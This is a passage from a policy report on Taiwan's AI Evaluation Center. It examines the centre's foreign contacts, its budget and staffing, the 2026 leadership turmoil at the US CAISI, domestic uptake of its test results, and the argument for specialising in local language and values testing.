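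The think tank's 2024 proposal included a similar route for Chinese universities and research organisations. If members used this route for both Taiwan and China, Beijing might object to the Taiwanese observers, or it might tolerate them as it tolerates Taiwan's participation in APEC. There is no public evidence that the Network has adopted the proposal. Another idea is for countries to share a regional institute, as EU members do, but this offers Taiwan little because it belongs to no comparable bloc.

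### The bilateral record

Taiwan does not belong to the Network but could still work with the Network's members individually. The table lists the main official and expert contacts on AI or related testing.

| Date | Partner | Contact | Main subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | US | NIST's director in Taiwan | Cybersecurity | Visit and statement of intent |
| March 2024 | UK | Taiwanese delegation in London | AI evaluation and standards | Visit, with proposals |
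| September 2024 | US | Taiwan's science minister at NIST | Chips, standards, AI policy | Visit |
| October 2025 | South Korea | Korean expert at a symposium in Taiwan | Sovereign AI | Expert exchange |
| January 2026 | Japan | Japanese academic at the digital ministry | AI governance | Visit |
| January 2026 | US | Economic dialogue in Washington | AI governance, training data | Statement of intent |
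| September 2026 | US | Taiwan's digital minister in Washington | Model evaluation, cybersecurity | Visit |

No row records joint testing.

### London, March 2024

Two officials from the Administration for Digital Industries, AIEC's parent agency, and three ITRI managers spent a week in Britain three months after AIEC opened. *赴英國參訪國家量測基準中心（NPL）討論AI評測合作議題* (林 and 鍾, 2024) gives an unusually full account of the trip. The delegation visited the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards; the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre for AI and data science; and the British Standards Institution. These three run the AI Standards Hub, a British forum for AI standards.

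At the laboratory, Jiunn-Shiow Lin, then the agency's deputy head, said Taiwan had started testing AI products and systems earlier than other countries. Lin suggested regular exchanges and perhaps cross-validation, in which each side would check the other's results. At the Turing Institute, Lin described how AIEC used Taiwanese vocabulary and cultural references in its tests, and offered to find places in Taiwan to try out British tools. The institute invited the Taiwanese to an online workshop on 5 April. ITRI promised to attend and invited the institute to a forum in Taiwan at the end of the year.

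The Standards Institution's David Mudd welcomed further contact by email or online meeting. 林 and 鍾 said the two sides could explore common procedures for checking models and datasets. They also reported that the British organisations were quite interested in Taiwan's techniques and data, though the British hosts might have described their interest less strongly. The officials planned to begin by exchanging datasets and evaluation tools, build trust, and eventually have both sides test within the same framework.

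No public record shows an exchange of datasets, a cross-validation or a joint test, and none confirms that ITRI attended the workshop. Small follow-ups often go unreported, so this does not rule them out. But the ministry would have had good reason to announce a successful joint test, since it would have been good publicity for a new centre seeking foreign recognition.

The delegation's itinerary did not include the UK AISI, then four months old. The officials' report suggests that they were not looking for that sort of body, though they may have asked for a meeting and failed to get one. They had come to learn about standards and certification, and they met people who work in that field. Their summary of British AI policy runs from 2014 to the national strategy of 2021 and leaves out both the Bletchley summit and the institute.

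### Washington, 2023 to 2026

Taiwan has had direct contact with NIST, CAISI's parent agency, despite its diplomatic status. In September 2023 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, brought 13 firms to Taiwan on a cybersecurity trade mission and met President Tsai Ing-wen, Taipei Times (2023) reported. Locascio and Taiwan's economics minister agreed to increase cooperation on cybersecurity, according to Focus Taiwan. A year later Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, visited Locascio in Maryland, where they discussed semiconductors, AI policy and standards for emerging technologies, according to Taiwan News. NIST's AI institute co-founded the Network about two months later, but there is no report that Wu and Locascio discussed it.

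The most formal bilateral commitment came on 27 January 2026 at the sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, a regular meeting of senior officials from Taiwan and the United States. MODA announced a consensus on deepening cooperation in AI governance, among other fields. Its English statement describes the two governments as both having reached a consensus and still being "in discussion" about a trustworthy body of traditional Chinese text for language models. They also explored working together in third countries to promote trustworthy AI.

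Other Taiwanese accounts describe different levels of commitment. *Taiwan, U.S. to agree several areas of economic security cooperation* (Tseng, Mazzetta and Huang, 2026) reports that the economics ministry spoke of ties between companies to develop language-model applications for traditional Chinese databanks. Taiwan Today, the government's own news service, says only that the two sides "discussed" the text collection (*Taiwan, US reinforce digital cooperation*, 2026). The safest reading is that the two sides stated an intent to cooperate on training data. None of the three accounts mentions testing models together.

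Taiwan's model tests were an important topic when digital minister Lin Yi-jing (also spelled Lin Yi-ching) led a delegation to Washington in September 2026. Newtalk's *林宜敬率團訪美華府 從AI到資安深化台美數位韌性合作* (2026) gives the fullest account of the ministry's statement. Lin explained that Taiwan gives the results to developers so that they can improve their models. He also quoted George Orwell on controlling the past and warned that some authoritarian states were trying to use AI to reinterpret history. A similar concern lay behind CAISI's test of DeepSeek for Chinese Communist Party narratives, and CAISI and Taiwan's center could plausibly compare test questions.

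It is not known whether the delegation met NIST or CAISI. The ministry named four think tanks and three companies (Meta, OpenAI and Amazon) that the delegation met, but not the American government departments. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026) refers only to "United States officials". The ministry's omission is weak evidence against a substantial meeting. Naming either agency would have helped the ministry show that foreign governments take AIEC seriously, but agencies sometimes ask visitors from Taiwan to be discreet.

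The delegation also discussed frontier AI with American officials, mainly for cyber defence. The ministry counts about 2.6 million cyberattacks on Taiwan a day and hopes for closer exchanges on advanced models to help protect government systems and infrastructure. Taiwan's interests are closest to CAISI's in this area, although Taiwan approached the talks as a prospective user of powerful models rather than a tester.

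### Asia, Europe and Canada

Contacts with other members are more limited. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) lists two in its *International AI Expert Exchange*. At a symposium in October 2025, Hayun Kang of a South Korean policy institute advised smaller nations to concentrate on how they use AI so that their languages are not marginalized. In January 2026, the Japanese academic Arisa Ema visited and discussed public participation and the differences between Taiwanese and Japanese AI governance. Neither expert represented an AI safety institute. AIEC's parent agency went to Tokyo in August 2026, but the purpose was to help Taiwanese software companies find customers, according to MODA.

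There is no documented meeting on AI evaluation between Taiwan and either Singapore or the EU. AIEC borrowed from EU rules when it wrote its tests, but this did not require contact with the EU. The lack of a documented meeting with Singapore is more surprising, given Singapore's interest in testing models across Asian languages. A Taiwanese delegation led by Lin Yi-jing, then a deputy minister, was in Ottawa within days of the Network's launch. 林, 錢 and colleagues (2025) recount in *受邀出席波士頓全球論壇（Boston Global Forum）及順訪美加相關機構出國報告* that the talks there covered online fraud, payments from platforms to news media, and digital identity.

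### Recognition for drone testing

Taiwanese testers have won formal recognition abroad in a related field. On the day of the January 2026 dialogue, ITRI signed an agreement with the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a US-based industry body, to assess the cybersecurity of drones in Taiwan for the association's Green UAS programme. ITRI became the programme's first cybersecurity assessor outside the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's ITRI joins top global program as cybersecurity assessor* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, publicly welcomed the agreement.

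ITRI's drone agreement gives a Taiwanese laboratory a defined role in an American scheme, which none of AIEC's known foreign contacts has done. The comparison is limited, because drone security is very different from language models and a trade association can admit Taiwanese organizations without causing a diplomatic dispute. 中央社 reported in July 2026 that the digital ministry wants to sell AI evaluation abroad as other countries build sovereign AI. Foreign buyers will want some assurance that the tests are sound, and a similar agreement between laboratories could provide it without the Network first having to decide on Taiwan's status.

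## How much capacity and influence AIEC has

AIEC's planned workload is small, and no ministry or public buyer is known to require its tests. But some Taiwanese companies advertise their AIEC results, and the digital ministry plans to give other ministries testing tools in 2027. The US institute, CAISI, is a less stable point of comparison than the UK institute because it lost two directors in 2026 and has stopped publishing its research.

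### Money, staff and computers

AIEC's work appears to fall under a project to build an "AI evaluation environment", run by its parent agency, the Administration for Digital Industries. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs lists the project in the agency's 2027 budget as one of 35 in a programme costing NT$6.3 billion, or roughly US$200 million. The programme also funds robots, satellite services and baseball data, so the total is almost useless for estimating AIEC's cost.

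The agency's staff numbers don't show how many people work for AIEC either. The agency plans for 169 posts in 2027, six more than in its 2026 budget, but AIEC is not one of its nine units. AIEC also depends on staff at ITRI and the National Institute of Cyber Security, whom the agency does not employ.

The agency aimed to have 140 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, in a shared pool by the end of 2026. The pool is for companies, and there is no sign that AIEC uses it. AIEC may not need much hardware. When it tests a model through an API, the model runs on the developer's computers, and testing a downloaded model takes far less computing than training one.

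Budget figures are clearer for the US and UK institutes than for AIEC. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which implies about $80 million for the UK AISI.

| Body | Figure | Year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIEC's parent agency | NT$6.3 billion | 2027 plan | 35 projects, most unrelated to AIEC |
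| AIEC's parent agency | 169 posts | 2027 plan | The whole agency |
| Industry computing pool | 140 graphics processors | 2026 target | Companies' use |
| AI evaluation project | 25 product evaluations | 2026 target, cumulative | Taiwanese products and systems |
| AI evaluation project | 15 product evaluations | 2027 target, cumulative | Taiwanese products and systems |
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Reported November 2026 | The whole centre |
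| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | Implied by the same report | The whole institute |

These figures allow a comparison between the UK and US institutes, but not with AIEC. Judging from the kind of work each does, not from financial accounts, AIEC probably costs much less than the UK AISI, because putting exam questions to a chatbot is cheaper than building mock company networks and hiring people who can attack them.

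### A target that went down

The agency's target for 2026 was a cumulative 25 evaluations of Taiwanese AI products or systems, but its target for 2027 is a cumulative 15. Since a cumulative total cannot fall, the agency has presumably restarted the count or lowered its target. The targets for both years also include four home-grown testing technologies, which in the 2026 plan covered language models and systems that detect, classify or generate images.

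AIEC's September 2026 ranking covers 188 language models, far more than either target, but adding a model to the ranking takes less work than evaluating a product. Once AIEC has its exam questions, software can put them to another model with little extra work. A product evaluation involves a particular company's settings and intended use, and somebody has to review the resulting report.

It is hard to tell how many of these evaluations AIEC has completed. The agency's summaries of its achievements from 2024 to mid-2026 are detailed enough to include attendance at its digital content hub's events, but they don't mention AI evaluation. The ministry's reviews of 41 projects for 2025 don't cover the evaluation project either. AIEC did some work in this period, since APMIC's model passed its test, but the agency would have had good reason to mention a long list of successful evaluations if it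 had one.

### CAISI's troubled year

CAISI began looking for stable leadership in April 2026 and still had not found it in November. Its first new director that year, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote that many people blamed Burns's departure on the administration's hostility towards his former employer.

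Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned three months later, in July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters journalist Courtney Rozen. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became acting director and kept that job.

Control of the centre was also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By then CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

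Critics of the move told the Associated Press that political pressure could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

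The most important change for a comparison with Taiwan is that CAISI stopped publishing. In his letter, Khanna asked in particular why CAISI no longer released information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, the one area where its work overlaps with AIEC's. AIEC's monthly rankings are thin, but they now give the public more regular information than CAISI does. CAISI still has access to leading developers' models before release, which AIEC lacks. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

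### Who uses AIEC's results

The ministry's September 2026 press conference is the best evidence of interest from the rest of the Taiwanese government. Officials from the justice ministry, the education ministry and the Financial Supervisory Commission attended. According to 邱, Jiunn-Shiow Lin, by then head of the Administration for Digital Industries, said ministries would supply the rules and professional knowledge in their fields as a basis for tests. But supplying material for a test is a much smaller commitment than acting on its results, and none of the three bodies is known to have promised to require models to pass or to avoid those that do badly.

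Under the 2027 budget, the agency plans to provide tools for assessing and testing high-risk AI, to help other ministries carry out the AI Basic Act. This makes AIEC more likely to have a role in the system the Act created, although sector regulators will still decide what to do with the tools.

Public purchasing would be a quicker route to influence. The same agency arranges framework contracts, which let government bodies buy listed software and cloud services on agreed terms. Government bodies ordered NT$10.7 billion through these contracts in 2025. If the agency required chatbots to pass AIEC's test before listing them, companies would have a strong reason to take it. There is no public evidence that the agency requires this. The ministry's reviewers have recommended improving quality control for the contracts and gradually introducing security standards, but they did not mention AI evaluation.

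The agency promotes SEMI E187, a cybersecurity standard for chip-making equipment. The chipmaker TSMC has helped by requiring its suppliers to comply, and by June 2026 two testing laboratories were close to accreditation under that scheme. AIEC has no known customer with comparable leverage.

AIEC's results have some commercial value. After APMIC's model passed, a mashdigi headline described it as one of Taiwan's first "trustworthy" models for traditional Chinese, a claim a small developer would want to make to customers. At the September event, representatives of APMIC, Yating, Foxconn's research institute and another Taiwanese company spoke about submitting models and agreed that outside evaluation helps developers find weaknesses and users choose a suitable model. The ministry organised the event, so companies with complaints were unlikely to be speaking, but developers seem to find the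 tests useful.

Influence on foreign developers is much harder to find. Taipei Tech recorded that Meta and Microsoft attended AIEC's launch, but no foreign developer is publicly known to have submitted a model since or changed one because of a result. A company could have corrected its model's answer about the highest mountain in "our country" without telling anyone. AIEC could look for such changes by publishing each model's scores over time, though only the developer could confirm the cause.

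### The hope of exporting evaluation

The ministry wants to take Taiwan's experience in AI evaluation abroad, and hopes that Taiwanese software companies will turn their work on sovereign AI into products that help other countries build models with a local character. No foreign government or company is known to have bought or adopted AIEC's methods.

The 2027 budget sets a target of 12 export deals worth NT$240 million for digital products in general, but its targets for AI evaluation are all domestic. Another country could not use the questions from Taiwan's university entrance exam or values test, even in translation. It could buy the software and the procedure, then write its own questions. That might appeal to a small country with its own language and few AI specialists.

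### What officials claim and what outsiders think

Tang claimed that none of AIEC's counterparts tested for as broad a range of risks. This was defensible as a description of AIEC's list of qualities, but it did not fit the working tests, which covered only half of that list and no dangerous capabilities.

The best-known outside judgement is less flattering, though it covers Taiwan's AI policy as a whole. The Asia Group, a business consultancy, described Taiwan's approach as "pro-innovation rule-taking" in a study reported by Taipei Times in September 2024. The firm also argued that Taiwan's contested sovereignty, and its resulting exclusion from many international institutions, would limit its ability to set the global AI agenda. George Chen, who heads the firm's Taiwan and Hong Kong offices, was more encouraging, saying that Taiwan had paid early attention to AI governance and urging it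 to export its experience through allies such as the United States and Japan.

"Rule-taking" was a fair label for AIEC when the study came out, since AIEC had borrowed most of its test items from abroad and its risk levels from the EU. The ministry's 2027 policy plan still describes the national certification system as a way to help companies meet international rules. But the study predates the monthly rankings and the Basic Act, and Taiwan's 2026 risk framework has since dropped the European levels. The Taiwan values test, whatever its faults, was not adopted from abroad. The study's point about sovereignty holds up better, since Taiwan is still outside the Network.

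The Asia Group's judgement is more than two years old and is about something broader than AIEC, but there seems to be no newer independent assessment of AIEC itself. Most of the recent praise comes from the ministry and companies it invited.

### Sensible specialisation or dependence?

AIEC's narrow role can be viewed favourably or unfavourably. In the favourable view, AIEC need not test every general ability and can focus on local knowledge instead. Company representatives at the September event made a similar argument about developing models, saying that Taiwanese developers need not match the international models in every general ability and could build on local knowledge.

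The UK AISI has little reason to check whether a chatbot uses Taiwanese vocabulary or describes Taiwanese banking law accurately. If Taiwan does not test for these things, probably nobody will. Frontier-risk testing benefits from early access to models, but American developers have little reason to give that access to a government that does not regulate them. A small Taiwanese copy of the UK AISI might spend years repeating work that Taiwan can read about for free. Meanwhile, an unfair hiring tool or a chatbot that leaks identity card numbers could harm Taiwanese users now.

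The case against AIEC is strong, though no named critic appears to have made it in detail. Taiwan cannot keep frontier risks out by choosing not to test for them. Attackers abroad can use a powerful model against Taiwanese networks whether or not anyone in Taiwan subscribes to it, and the ministry already counts millions of attacks a day. The UK AISI chose to publish its test of two OpenAI models, but Taiwan had no part in designing the test and has no right to see the results that the institute keeps private. CAISI has published no results since the summer, which shows that even the public results can stop.

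Foreign tests may also miss what matters most to Taiwan. A British test network may not resemble a Taiwanese power company's systems, and a safeguard that works in English may work less well on requests in traditional Chinese.

Specialisation is the better starting point, because AIEC's local tests fill a gap and it has no evident means of matching the UK AISI. But this assumes that other governments will keep testing frontier models and sharing their findings with Taiwan, and it already looks doubtful that the US will.

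Taiwan could reduce its dependence without building a large new institute. The ministry's 2027 plan includes a cyber range where staff who protect critical infrastructure can practise attack and defence. Taiwanese testers could also run AI models there, starting with open-weight models. They would get results later than the UK AISI does for the most advanced models, but they would test the models against systems like Taiwan's own. The ministry has not announced any such use.
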